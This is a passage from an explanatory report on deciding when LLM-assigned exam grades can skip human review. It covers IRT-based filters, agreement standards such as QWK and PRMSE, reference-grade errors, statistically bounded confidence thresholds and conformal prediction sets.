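The gap can reveal an isolated mistake, but it will probably miss one that the machine makes on every student's answer. If the machine wrongly refuses a mark to the whole class, the item looks very hard, so the predicted scores are also zero. Kortemeyer and Nöhl's data contained four faulty rubric items, two with copying errors and two that required a correct explanation without stating one. None was clearly visible in the gaps, possibly because few students attempted those parts.

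IRT also needs many students. The method breaks down if there are more rubric items than students, according to Kortemeyer and Nöhl, so it is of little use to a teacher with one class.

### What the filter achieved

Kortemeyer and Nöhl tested the method on a thermodynamics exam that 252 engineering students took at ETH Zurich. GPT-4o transcribed the handwriting, and GPT-4 Turbo graded each part ten times. They compared the average of the ten scores with the IRT prediction. They measured agreement with human graders by *R*², the share of the variation in the human graders' totals explained by a straight-line fit to the model's totals.

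When the researchers accepted only grades with gaps below 0.5, they kept 80% of the grades, with an *R*² of 0.72. When they also sent every grade with little or no credit to people, a step that requires no IRT, they kept 50% and *R*² rose to 0.91. A stricter setting reached 0.96 but kept only 21%. Changing the limit on the gap made little difference except at the extremes.

The widely repeated figure of about 70% of items going to manual review comes from a later study with GPT-5, *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025). The study used 342 students' exams, and the figure depends on the setting.

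| Setting | Accepted | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.85 |
| Gap of at most 0.3 | 81% | 0.89 |
| Gap of at most 0.2, and at least 10% credit | about 30% | 0.95 |

(Levine and colleagues give 0.85 for the filtered grades, but that is the unfiltered figure.)

The strictest setting again sends human graders nearly every answer that the machine marked as incorrect. For the rest, it allows a gap of at most 0.2, so the machine can award a full mark without review only if the student already had at least an 80% chance of earning it according to the statistics. The machine therefore grades alone mainly where its grade was predictable before it read the answer. The exam was also a hard test for IRT, because it had only 18 rubric items and many students put little effort into the open questions.

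A high *R*² doesn't guarantee a low risk. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini grade 296 students' exams. When they accepted only the answers it gave full marks, *R*² between its totals and the human totals was about 0.98, yet 20% of the accepted marks were higher than the human ones. The totals matched closely because students with more accepted answers had higher totals from both graders. The errors averaged only 0.12 points per accepted answer, but a school with a 5% risk target would have to reject this rule.

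The same study provides the clearest check on the IRT gap, and filtering by the gap did not reduce risk when every mismatch with the human grade counts as an error. Accepting gaps of up to 0.5 kept 85% of the grades, but the share that exactly matched the human grade was 64% both before and after filtering. For short answers, the share fell from 74% to 73%. Many marks came in steps of a quarter point, and a limit of 0.5 can't catch errors that small.

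### Is it fair to flag a surprising mark?

A student could object that this method judges people by their other answers. If the two invented students above write the same sentence and the machine gives both a mark, only the weaker student's grade goes to a teacher. Cvengros and Kortemeyer raise a related concern, that students may find the filter harder to accept because it is complex and not very transparent.

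One reply is that a flag changes who grades the answer, not the mark. Kortemeyer and Nöhl say that the estimated ability isn't meant to determine grades. Review can also help the student. In the calculus exam, a strong student made a sign error early in a problem but continued correctly. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later work, but GPT-5 didn't, and gave one point instead of two. The filter flagged the grades because they were so unexpected for this student, so in real use a person would have corrected the mark.

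The filter also favors students who did well elsewhere on the exam, which is a more serious unfairness. If a weaker student had written the solution in that example, the machine's low mark would have matched the prediction and might have stood. Likewise, if the machine wrongly gives both invented students a zero, only the stronger one gets a review. If it wrongly gives both a mark, the stronger one keeps it and the weaker one probably loses it.

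Sending every zero to a person solves the first problem, because no student then loses a mark without human review. It doesn't solve the second, and reviewing the zeros accounts for much of the extra work in these studies. The Kortemeyer studies don't compare error rates among accepted grades for strong and weak students, so the size of the effect is unknown. In the thermodynamics exam, large gaps were associated more with particular students than with particular rubric items. Kortemeyer and Nöhl suspect that unclear handwriting was the cause, which wouldn't affect typed answers.

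## What counts as a reliable grade when human graders disagree?

So far, a machine's grade has counted as wrong whenever it differed from the reference grade. But reference grades come from people, who also make mistakes. Suppose 50 of the reference grades for 1,000 answers are wrong. A grader that made no mistakes would disagree with those 50, so it would appear to have a 5% risk, and a school with a 2% target would reject it.

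Wrong reference grades can also hide the machine's errors. When only two grades are possible, a machine and a human who are both wrong give the same grade, so the machine's grade counts as right. The table assumes that 5% of reference grades are wrong.

| Machine's true risk | Machine's errors that the reference shares | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | not applicable | 5% |
| 5% | as many as chance would produce | 9.5% |
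| 5% | half | 5% |
| 5% | all | 0% |

If the true risk is *m*, the reference grades have an error rate of *e*, and the two kinds of error are independent, the measured risk is *m* + *e* − 2*me*. A school rarely knows how much the errors overlap, so it can't simply subtract a 5% reference error rate from the measured risk.

Errors in the reference grades may be rarer among answers that skip human review than across the whole exam, because doubtful answers are the ones sent to people. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tested models on riddles, found that human graders disagreed more often on answers where two LLM judges also disagreed.

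### How often do human graders agree?

In *Foundations for AI-Assisted Formative Assessment Feedback*, Lloyd, Beckman and colleagues had several people use a detailed rubric to score 1,935 students' answers to six short-answer tasks. Every pair of graders had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, above 0.74.

Yes-or-no rubric items can produce closer agreement. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers checked answers that language models had written to Brazilian university entrance questions. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of 200 rubric judgments, while an LLM grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and the other on 87%. If the reviewers made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong about 2.8% of the time. This estimate would miss mistakes they both made.

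Proofs are harder to grade consistently. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on 87% of grades for solution quality, while the graduate assistants and an LLM agreed on 67%. The LLM often found a real mistake but took off more credit for it, probably because the rubric left graders to decide whether an error was "major" or "minor".

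Graders can also disagree when neither has misread the answer. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), the two authors regraded ten chat-based exams and disagreed partly because one averaged the grades for each portion, while the other followed the stated policy of using the weakest portion's grade. Applying the same method to both sets of grades halved the disagreement.

Graders who know each other well can use an unclear rubric for years without noticing the problem. AACSB's *Scoring Students' Critical Thinking at Scale* (2026) notes that human raters develop informal shared understandings of what a rubric means. An LLM can't use those unless somebody writes them down. In *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025), the model's grades were closest to the human grader's on checklist items and furthest from them on items with subjective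 wording.

### When the machine and the reference differ, which is right?

Studies that re-examined the disagreements have reached different conclusions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) sided with the human experts on students' mathematics. The experts had consistently required the steps in the rubric, while the LLM was too generous to solutions that looked plausible. In two of the cases, the LLM identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks.

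In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's o1 differed from the human grader on one rubric item in each of two pieces of bar-exam writing. Its reading of the rubric looked reasonable both times, but two items are very little evidence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found clearer mistakes in the reference labels of a question-answering dataset, where annotators judged 26 answers to be correct that the labels had marked incorrect. Lists of acceptable answers are often incomplete, and a model answer for a school test can be incomplete too.

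Reviewing only the grades where the machine and the reference disagree makes the machine look more accurate than it is. Suppose a gate accepts 400 grades and 30 differ from the reference, a measured risk of 7.5%. An expert reviews the 30 and agrees with the machine on 12, which lowers the figure to 4.5%. But nobody has checked the other 370 grades. If the machine and the reference are both wrong on 7 of them, the true risk is 6.25%. To avoid this, the expert should also grade a random sample of the answers where the two agree, without seeing either grade.

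### Four standards a school could use

A fixed error rate, such as 5%, is the easiest standard to explain to a student. Its weakness, shown in the table above, is that the result depends more on mistakes in the reference grades as the target gets lower.

A QWK of 0.70 or 0.80 suits questions worth several marks, although it shifts with the mix of grades that the gate accepts.

The third option is to require the machine to agree with human graders as well as they agree with each other. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) used this test to justify an LLM grader for factual questions. The grader's kappa was 0.97 with one annotator and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.95 between the two annotators.

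This comparison can be misleading if the reference is an average of two human marks. Averaging cancels some of the graders' random errors, so it is easier to agree with the average than with one grader. Uto (2026) simulated this effect in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, using 1,000 answers, marks from 0 to 10 and different amounts of random error. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK).

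| Standard deviation of each human's errors | One human with the other | A grader as accurate as one human, with the average | A perfect grader with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | 0.895 | 0.919 | 0.961 |
| 2 marks | 0.683 | 0.749 | 0.890 |
| 3 marks | 0.482 | 0.563 | 0.797 |

In the middle row, a machine with a QWK of 0.70 against the average would be less accurate than either human grader, even though its QWK is higher than the 0.683 between the two humans. Another problem, shown in the bottom row, is that the standard is easiest to meet where human grading is worst.

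Averaging human grades can also make the human graders look more reliable than they are. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) points out that its two graders correlated closely with the reconciled grades because those grades were based on the graders' own. A fairer test uses a separate person's grades as the reference. The school compares both the machine's grades and another human grader's grades with that reference, using only the answers that the gate accepted.

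The fourth option is an expert-adjudicated grade. For their private datasets, Li and colleagues had two experts grade each answer and a third settle any disagreement. For the public ones, they accepted the existing labels. Adjudication improves the reference, so a school can combine it with any of the other three standards. It requires at least two expert readings per answer, and it can miss an error that both experts make. It is probably worth doing for the few hundred answers that test a gate, but not for a whole exam.

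### Where the figure of 0.70 comes from

Most conventions in automated scoring go back to a 2012 paper by three researchers at ETS, a large American testing organization: Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the three criteria that testing programs took from it:

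- a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores
- a QWK less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans
- average machine and human scores less than 0.15 standard deviations apart

The usual reason for the 0.70 threshold is that a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variance in scores. That is a modest requirement for a machine that grades alone. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scores that complement human scoring in high-stakes tests, where a person may still read the answer.

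ETS's later guidance is more cautious about universal cutoffs. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, say that there is generally no single acceptable threshold. They prefer a measure called the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which compares the machine with the "true score", meaning the average mark that an answer would get from many human graders:

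- PRMSE = 1 − (*D* − *V*) ÷ *T*

Here *D* is the mean squared difference between the machine's marks and one human's, *V* is the variance of the human's random errors, and *T* is the variance of the true scores. If *D* is 0.5, *V* is 0.3 and *T* is 1, PRMSE is 0.80. Without the correction for human error, it would be 0.50. To estimate *V*, a school needs two human grades for a sample of the answers.

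McCaffrey and colleagues suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, or about 0.95 if the machine directly replaces human graders. Between those figures, the threshold should rise with the stakes of the test and the question's share of the total score. They also report that when the QWK between human graders is below 0.60, ETS's scoring models have nearly always been too inaccurate to use.

PRMSE and QWK can give very different results. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a QWK of 0.86, well above the conventional threshold, and a PRMSE of 0.25. The older measures are still used, however. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* (2024), on the state's school tests, lists exact agreement and QWK among its metrics. ETS based its advice largely on models trained to predict human scores, so an LLM that grades directly from a rubric may need other checks.

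### Wrong passes and wrong fails

The right standard also depends on who suffers from a mistake. If a licensing test passes an electrician who can't isolate a circuit safely, the customers are at risk. If it fails a competent one, that person loses work and has to pay for another attempt. On a practice quiz, a wrong mark does little harm if the student can question it.

The rule for accepting a grade without review, that its probability of being right is at least 1 − *r*/*e*, can use a different *e* for each kind of error. Here *r* is how bad a human review is, and *e* is how bad the error is. Suppose a school considers wrongly refusing a mark 20 times as bad as a human review, and wrongly awarding one 5 times as bad. It should then accept a grade of "incorrect" only if the grade is at least 95% likely to be right, but a grade of "correct" if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

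A single risk figure doesn't show whether a machine grades too generously or too harshly, so a school should count the two kinds of error separately. The LLM grader in *BLUEX v2* erred mostly by awarding marks that the human graders didn't, while ChatGPT marked the mechanical ventilation answers more harshly than the human did.

### The same errors over twenty questions

Suppose an exam has 20 questions worth five marks each, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. The machine's grade is off by one mark on 20% of answers, and errors on different questions are independent. There are two cases to compare. Each error is equally likely to add or remove a mark in the first, while every error removes one in the second.

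| | Random errors | Harsh errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong grades | 4 | 4 |
| Average change in the total | 0 | −4 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| A student who deserves 52 fails | 10% | 79% |
| A student who deserves 47 passes | 10% | 0% |

Although the error rate on each question is the same, the student who deserves 52 is about eight times as likely to fail under the harsh grader. A student who deserves 60 is almost certain to pass in both cases, because losing three marks can change the result only near the pass mark. On an exam with 40 such questions instead of 20, the standard deviation of the random errors would grow only from 2.0 to 2.8 marks, while the average loss from harshness would double to 8.

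Consistent harshness is easier to correct than random error if the school knows about it. Adding four marks to every total would cut the 52-mark student's chance of failing from 79% to about 9%. This works only if the machine is equally harsh to everyone. AACSB found that AI scored weaker responses more conservatively than people did but came closer to human scores on strong ones, so a flat correction would help stronger students too much and weaker students too little.

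*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* shows that grading errors can cancel out very little when question scores are added up. With a strict prompt, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by an average of 2.29 points per question on a seven-question exam, and by 15.96 points on the total. The total would have been off by 16.03 points if all of each student's errors had gone in the same direction, and by roughly 6 if the errors had been independent.

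A more generous prompt reduced the errors for all six models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error on the total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00. But the correlation between its totals and the human ones also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so its ranking of students got worse. Those correlations are rough because there were only 28 students.

A mistake on one question can also matter if the test is short. Casabianca and colleagues altered a machine's scores on one two-mark question in an English test that 11,532 students had taken. In one version they made the scores more generous, and the resulting QWK was 0.78, above the conventional minimum of 0.70. On the full 32-question test, 99% of students still got the same performance level as with human scores. When the researchers cut the test to 16 questions, only 92% did.

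### Should a machine have to be better than a person?

The main argument for a stricter standard is that machines make different kinds of errors than people do. McCaffrey and colleagues expect human graders' random errors to be unrelated to anything else about the student, but they can't assume this of a machine. Schools can also divide an exam among several people so that one harsh grader affects only some of the answers, whereas any bias in a model grading alone can affect all of them. Adding a second model may not help much, since the judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors.

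Earlier claims that machines matched human graders also call for caution. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that a much-publicized 2012 study lacked the data to support its claim that machines scored essays as accurately as people. Half of the study's "essays" were one paragraph long.

The argument against a stricter rule is that it holds machines to an ideal that human graders don't meet either. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* concedes that trust in human scoring rests partly on faith that training and agreement checks catch the biases that matter. If a school rejects a machine that is as accurate as its teachers, students wait longer for grades that are no more reliable. A school can also test a machine for bias on thousands of old answers, which it could hardly ask a teacher to grade.

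The stricter standard makes most sense for errors that push many students' marks the same way, because these errors add up over an exam and a single model can make them for every student. It is harder to justify for the overall error rate. A school could reasonably require the machine to be as accurate as one trained grader, and set a much tighter limit on how far its average marks differ from human ones. McCaffrey and colleagues advise everyone involved to agree on these limits before the evaluation, so that nobody chooses a standard because the machine has already met it.

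## How should the threshold be set, and what can it guarantee?

To set a threshold, a school first chooses a reliability target. People then grade a random sample of answers, called the calibration set, without seeing the machine's grades. The school sorts these answers by the machine's confidence and works down from the highest to find the lowest threshold at which the accepted grades still meet the target.

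The table shows an invented calibration set of 500 answers, of which the machine graded 390 correctly. The last column gives the error rate among only the grades that each row adds to the row above.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Error rate among added grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60 | 1 | 12% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 120 | 6 | 24% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 16 | 40% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
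| 0.85 | 260 | 25 | 52% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| 0.80 | 340 | 40 | 68% | 11.8% | 18.8% |
| 0.70 | 430 | 75 | 86% | 17.4% | 38.9% |
| None | 500 | 110 | 100% | 22.0% | 50.0% |

With a target of 10%, the school would choose 0.85 and accept 52% of the grades. Risk is averaged over all accepted grades, so this rule accepts some groups of grades that miss the target. Grades with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.90 are wrong 15% of the time, but the very accurate grades with the highest confidence bring the average down. A school that wanted every group of accepted grades to meet the target would have to set the threshold at 0.95. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use this stricter type of rule for factual questions. Their system releases an answer only if that answer's estimated probability of being right is above the threshold.

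### Fixed cut-offs, F1 and Youden's index

A fixed cut-off needs no graded answers. A school with a 10% target might accept every grade with a confidence of at least 0.90, assuming the scores are well calibrated. This happens to work in the table, but it often failed in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), where GPT-4 judged which of two summaries people would prefer. The target was 90% agreement with people, and a cut-off of 0.9 met it in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Because scores from LLM graders cluster near the top of the scale, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting thresholds relative to the scores that a particular model and method produce.

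Other rules do use graded answers but ignore the reliability target. Youden's index measures how well a threshold separates right grades from wrong ones:

- Youden's index = share of right grades accepted − share of wrong grades accepted

In the table, the index is highest at a threshold of 0.80, where the gate accepts 77% of the right grades and 36% of the wrong ones. Lowering the threshold raises the index only if the added grades are more accurate than the grader's overall average, which is 78% here. The rule is therefore more lenient for a worse grader: if the grader were right only 60% of the time, accepting a group of grades that were 65% accurate would raise the index.

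The F1 score, which Korthals and colleagues used for their programming course, treats the gate as an error detector:

- F1 = 2 × wrong grades sent to people ÷ (all grades sent to people + all wrong grades)

F1 is also highest at a threshold of 0.80, where it is 0.52. Adding a group of grades raises F1 if their error rate is below half the current F1, or about 26% here. Both rules lead to a risk of 11.8%, and both would choose the same threshold whether the school's target was 2% or 20%. They are reasonable general-purpose ways to balance missed errors against needless reviews, but a school with a target should use the target.

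### Thresholds before LLM graders

Researchers developed the target-based method for short answers with earlier graders, which had to be trained on graded answers to each question. *Preventing Critical Scoring Errors in Short Answer Scoring with Confidence Estimation* (Funayama, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) used confidence to filter out unreliable grades. In the best result, about half of the test answers remained after filtering, and none of them had a critical scoring error.

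In *Balancing Cost and Quality*, Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022) then added an explicit error limit. They trained BERT, a much smaller language model than today's chatbots, on ten English questions and on 17 Japanese questions from a test-preparation company. For each Japanese question they had 250 answers for training and 250 for testing. They split the training answers into five groups of 50 and graded each group with a model trained without it. Using all 250 of these results, they chose the threshold that accepted the most grades while keeping the error within the limit.

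The study compared three confidence signals: the probability of the grade, the variance a statistical model estimates for its own predictions, and a trust score. The trust score compares how far an answer is from the nearest training answer with the same grade and from the nearest one with a different grade. All three signals kept the error on test answers close to the limit in most settings, with no significant difference between them.

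Their limit applied to the whole exam, including the answers that people graded, which they assumed to be free of error. They measured error as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the given mark and the reference grade. Because only the machine's grades contribute errors, the two scales are related by:

- RMSE among accepted grades = RMSE over the whole exam ÷ √coverage

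An exam-wide error of 0.08 with 25% coverage therefore means an error of 0.16 among the grades that nobody reviewed. A school that copies this method should first decide which of these two errors its limit applies to.

Coverage also depended on how well human graders agreed. At the strictest error limit, it was twice as high for questions with above-average human agreement as for the rest. On the questions with low agreement, the error on test answers was below the limit. Funayama and colleagues explain that mistakes in the human grades made some correct, confident machine grades look wrong, which led to an unnecessarily strict threshold. They expect a grader to recheck such cases in practice, although rechecking only the disagreements can make the machine look too accurate.

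Cong and colleagues describe two later systems that chose thresholds in other ways. Bexte and colleagues, in *Scoring with Confidence?* (2024), graded answers by similarity, used the similarity score as the confidence score, and set thresholds in advance from measures of classification performance. Zehner and colleagues combined trained models with human graders and chose the threshold with the highest Youden's index.

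### How many graded answers are enough?

A calibration set is a sample, so the risk measured on it can be lower than the true risk. The simplest case is a threshold at which every accepted answer in the set was graded correctly. If the true risk is *b*, the chance of seeing no errors among *n* accepted answers is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. With a true risk of 5%, 59 accepted answers would all be graded correctly 4.8% of the time. So if all 59 are graded correctly, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below 5%. For a target of 10%, 29 correct grades with no errors are enough.

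If there are errors, the upper bound on the risk is the value of *b* at which so few errors would be just unlikely enough. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use this equation, where *k* is the number of errors and *δ* is the tolerated chance that the bound is wrong:

- Σ (*n* choose *j*) × *b*ʲ × (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

For two errors among 100 accepted answers and a *δ* of 5%, the bound is about 6.2%. The measured risk is 2%, but the school hasn't shown that the true risk is below 5%. This table shows how many accepted answers it would need to show that.

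| Errors among accepted answers | Needed to show risk below 5% | Needed to show risk below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 124 | 61 |
| 5 | 208 | 103 |
| 10 | 336 | 167 |

The smallest sample that can pass the test is rarely the best choice. With 59 accepted answers, the test allows no errors, so a gate with a true risk of 2% would pass only 30% of the time. With 208 accepted answers and up to five errors allowed, the same gate would pass 76% of the time.

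These numbers include only accepted answers. If the gate accepts a fifth of all answers, a school has to grade about 295 randomly chosen answers to get 59 accepted ones. If it has already fixed the threshold, it can avoid most of that work by sampling at random from only the answers above the threshold.

The equation also assumes that errors are independent. They may not be if each student contributes several answers, since one student's poor spelling or unusual phrasing could cause the machine to misgrade several of them. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole students rather than single answers when they calculate the uncertainty of their results. For a rough adjustment, a school can multiply the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*, where *m* is the number of accepted answers per student and *c* is the correlation between errors on the same student's answers.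 With ten answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 59 answers to 86.

### Why trying many thresholds weakens the bound

The bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. The procedure at the start of this section tries several and keeps the most lenient one that passes, which favors thresholds whose risk happened to be low in the sample. Suppose a school tests 20 thresholds, each on separate answers, and the true risk at each is just above the target. Each threshold has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In practice, the thresholds are tested on mostly the same answers, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

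In their tests of LLM judges, Jung and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that met a 90% agreement target on 500 calibration examples. With GPT-4, that threshold met the target on the remaining data in only 47.5% of runs. This is close to what one would expect, because a threshold that only just meets the target on the calibration examples is about as likely to miss it as to meet it on other data.

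One method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowance equally among the thresholds tested. Geifman and El-Yaniv test fewer thresholds by using binary search. They test the middle threshold, move to the stricter or more lenient half depending on the result, and repeat. For 500 answers this takes nine tests, so each gets a ninth of the allowance. Showing a risk below 5% then requires at least 102 accepted answers with no grading errors, instead of 59.

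Their results on image classifiers show why the margin is needed. In one test with a target of 2%, the risk on the calibration images was 1.19%, and the method calculated an upper bound of 1.97%. The risk on new images was 1.87%, which met the target but was about 57% higher than the calibration figure.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) allow a threshold to be used only if the data reject the hypothesis that its risk is too high. Bonferroni's correction works in this framework, but they find that fixed-sequence testing usually rejects more of these hypotheses. It starts at a strict threshold, moves down in an order fixed beforehand, and stops at the first hypothesis it can't reject. Each test can use the full 5% error level because, to approve any threshold that is too risky, the method must approve the earliest such threshold in the sequence, and the chance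 of that is at most 5%.

Here are the bounds for the first four thresholds in the invented example, each with 95% confidence.

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk in the sample | Upper bound | Below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 12% | 1.7% | 7.7% | yes |
| 0.95 | 24% | 5.0% | 9.6% | yes |
| 0.90 | 40% | 8.0% | 11.9% | no |
| 0.85 | 52% | 9.6% | 13.2% | no |

Fixed-sequence testing stops at 0.90, so the school uses 0.95 and accepts 24% of the grades instead of 52%. If it had divided the allowance equally among all seven thresholds in the first table, none would have passed and people would have had to grade everything. A larger calibration set would narrow the gap between the measured risk and the bound and let the school accept more grades.

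The sequence shouldn't start too high. A threshold that accepts only 20 calibration answers can't pass at a 10% target even if every grade is right, and the procedure would stop there. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues leave out thresholds that accept fewer than 25 examples. A school could choose its starting point from the confidence scores on an earlier exam, before looking at the calibration set.

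Jung and colleagues used fixed-sequence testing and allowed a 10% chance of missing the target. Their full system met the target in 90.8% of runs, just above the required 90%. The system passed difficult cases from cheaper models up to GPT-4, so its coverage of 55.7% isn't directly comparable with the 57.7% that GPT-4 reached with the untested threshold.

A simpler option is to split the graded answers in two. The school chooses a threshold on the first half, using any method it likes, and tests only that threshold on the second half, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. If the threshold fails, the school needs new graded answers to try again, so it should choose a threshold somewhat stricter than the lowest one that met the target on the first half.

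Learn then Test can also handle several limits at once. A school might require that at most 5% of the accepted "incorrect" grades are wrong, and at most 10% of the accepted "correct" grades. The method tests each threshold against both limits and keeps it only if it passes both tests. The allowance doesn't need to be divided further between the limits, because a threshold that breaks either limit is kept only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit.

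All these methods guarantee that, at least 95% of the time, a school that follows the procedure will get a threshold whose true risk is within the target. The guarantee covers the average over all accepted answers, not each student or type of answer. It requires the calibration set to be a random sample of the answers that the gate will handle, so it no longer applies if the answers change. Because the reference grades define what counts as an error, the methods can't correct for mistakes in those grades.

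### Conformal prediction returns a set of grades

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible grades that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of accepting or declining a single grade. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the true grade, not the share of answers that skip human review.

Suppose a school has 99 graded calibration answers and wants software to give each new answer a set of possible grades that contains the true grade 90% of the time. The software sorts the probabilities that the model gave to the true grades of the 99 calibration answers and takes the tenth lowest as the cutoff. For a new answer, it returns every grade with at least that probability. If the new answer comes from the same population as the calibration answers, the probability of its true grade is equally likely to take any of the 100 places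 in the combined ranking. The set misses the true grade only if that probability is in one of the ten lowest places, which happens 10% of the time.

The answer about the metal spoon deserved one mark, but the model gave a probability of 0.70 to a score of two, 0.20 to one and 0.10 to zero. With a cutoff of 0.15, the set is {1, 2}, which contains the true mark. With a cutoff of 0.25, the set is {2}, which looks more certain but leaves out the true mark.

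Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, applied this method to essays. They trained small open-weight models on three collections of graded essays, then used another 268 to 1,815 essays from each collection to set the cutoffs, with a target of 90%.

| Essays | Possible grades | Model | Sets with the true grade | Average grades per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP (school essays) | 11 | Llama-3 8B | 91% | 2.81 |
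| ASAP (school essays) | 11 | Qwen-2.5 3B | 91% | 3.51 |
| TOEFL11 | 3 | Llama-3 8B | 89% | 1.29 |
| TOEFL11 | 3 | Qwen-2.5 3B | 89% | 1.32 |
| Cambridge-FCE | 3 | Llama-3 8B | 88% | 1.74 |
| Cambridge-FCE | 3 | Qwen-2.5 3B | 95% | 2.30 |

The paper describes the results as within one percentage point of 90% on every dataset, but the Cambridge figures are 88% and 95%. With 373 essays for calibration and 373 for testing, a two-point difference is ordinary sampling error, while a five-point difference is larger than one would usually expect.

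The Cambridge results also show that the guarantee can hold even when the grader is poor. Qwen's single best grades agreed with the human grades hardly better than chance, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.16. Its sets still contained the true grade 95% of the time because they included, on average, 2.3 of the three possible grades.

### A single grade in the set is not proof of low risk

These sets could be used to decide which answers need human review, by accepting a grade when it is the only one in the set and sending the other answers to people. Karim and colleagues interpret single-grade sets as a sign of high certainty. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) built an image classification system that works similarly. It accepts the model's label when that is the only one in the set, and otherwise usually chooses the expert who is best at telling the labels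 in the set apart.

The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the single-grade sets on their own. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, show that it limits only the average miss rate over sets of all sizes. Larger sets are more likely to contain the true grade simply because they contain more grades, and this can hide a high error rate among the smallest. Suppose a school gets these results for 1,000 answers:

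| Grades in the set | Answers | Sets without the true grade | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Two or more | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The method's guarantee holds, but a school that accepts the single grades should expect 20% of them to be wrong. For systems that can decline to answer, Terven and colleagues likewise distinguish the chance of releasing a wrong answer from the error rate among released answers.

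If a share *s* of the answers have single-grade sets and the overall miss rate is *α*, a crude upper limit on the risk among those answers is *α* ÷ *s*, or 25% in this example. Llama-3's sets for the TOEFL11 essays averaged 1.29 grades, so between 71% and 86% of them held a single grade, if none were empty. With an overall miss rate of 11%, the risk among those single-grade sets could have been as high as 15%. The actual figure could be much lower, but Karim and colleagues don't report the error rate for single-grade sets.

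When there are only two possible grades, this gate is a threshold on label probability. With a cutoff of 0.15, a set contains a single grade exactly when the more probable grade has a probability above 0.85. Conformal prediction then accepts answers in the same order as any other gate based on that probability, but chooses the threshold for a different purpose. A school can treat "only one grade in the set" as a rule for accepting grades and test it with the binomial bound.

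The sets may be more useful for the answers that people review. A teacher who sees that a set contains both one mark and two marks knows which part of the rubric to check, although the set could also discourage the teacher from considering zero.

### One threshold for the exam or one for each question?

A pooled threshold uses graded answers from every question, so it needs far fewer of them than separate thresholds would. However, it guarantees only the average risk across questions. For example, an exam might have ten questions with equal numbers of accepted answers. If the risk is 3% on nine questions and 23% on the tenth, the overall risk is 5%. A school with a 5% target would meet it, even though nearly a quarter of the accepted grades on one question are wrong.

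Separate thresholds prevent this but require a lot of hand grading. To show a risk below 5% on a question where the gate accepts 30% of the answers, a school has to grade about 200 answers, or about 2,000 for ten questions, even if the machine makes no errors on the accepted ones. If the school also wants 95% confidence that all ten thresholds are sound, the allowed chance that any one is unsound falls to 0.5%, and the total rises to about 3,500. A large exam board could grade that many, but a class of 30 produces only 300 answers to ten questions.

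Separate thresholds may not remove all the variation. In tests by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, features of the responses significantly changed the relation between stated confidence and accuracy 73% of the time, while features of the question did so only 12% of the time.

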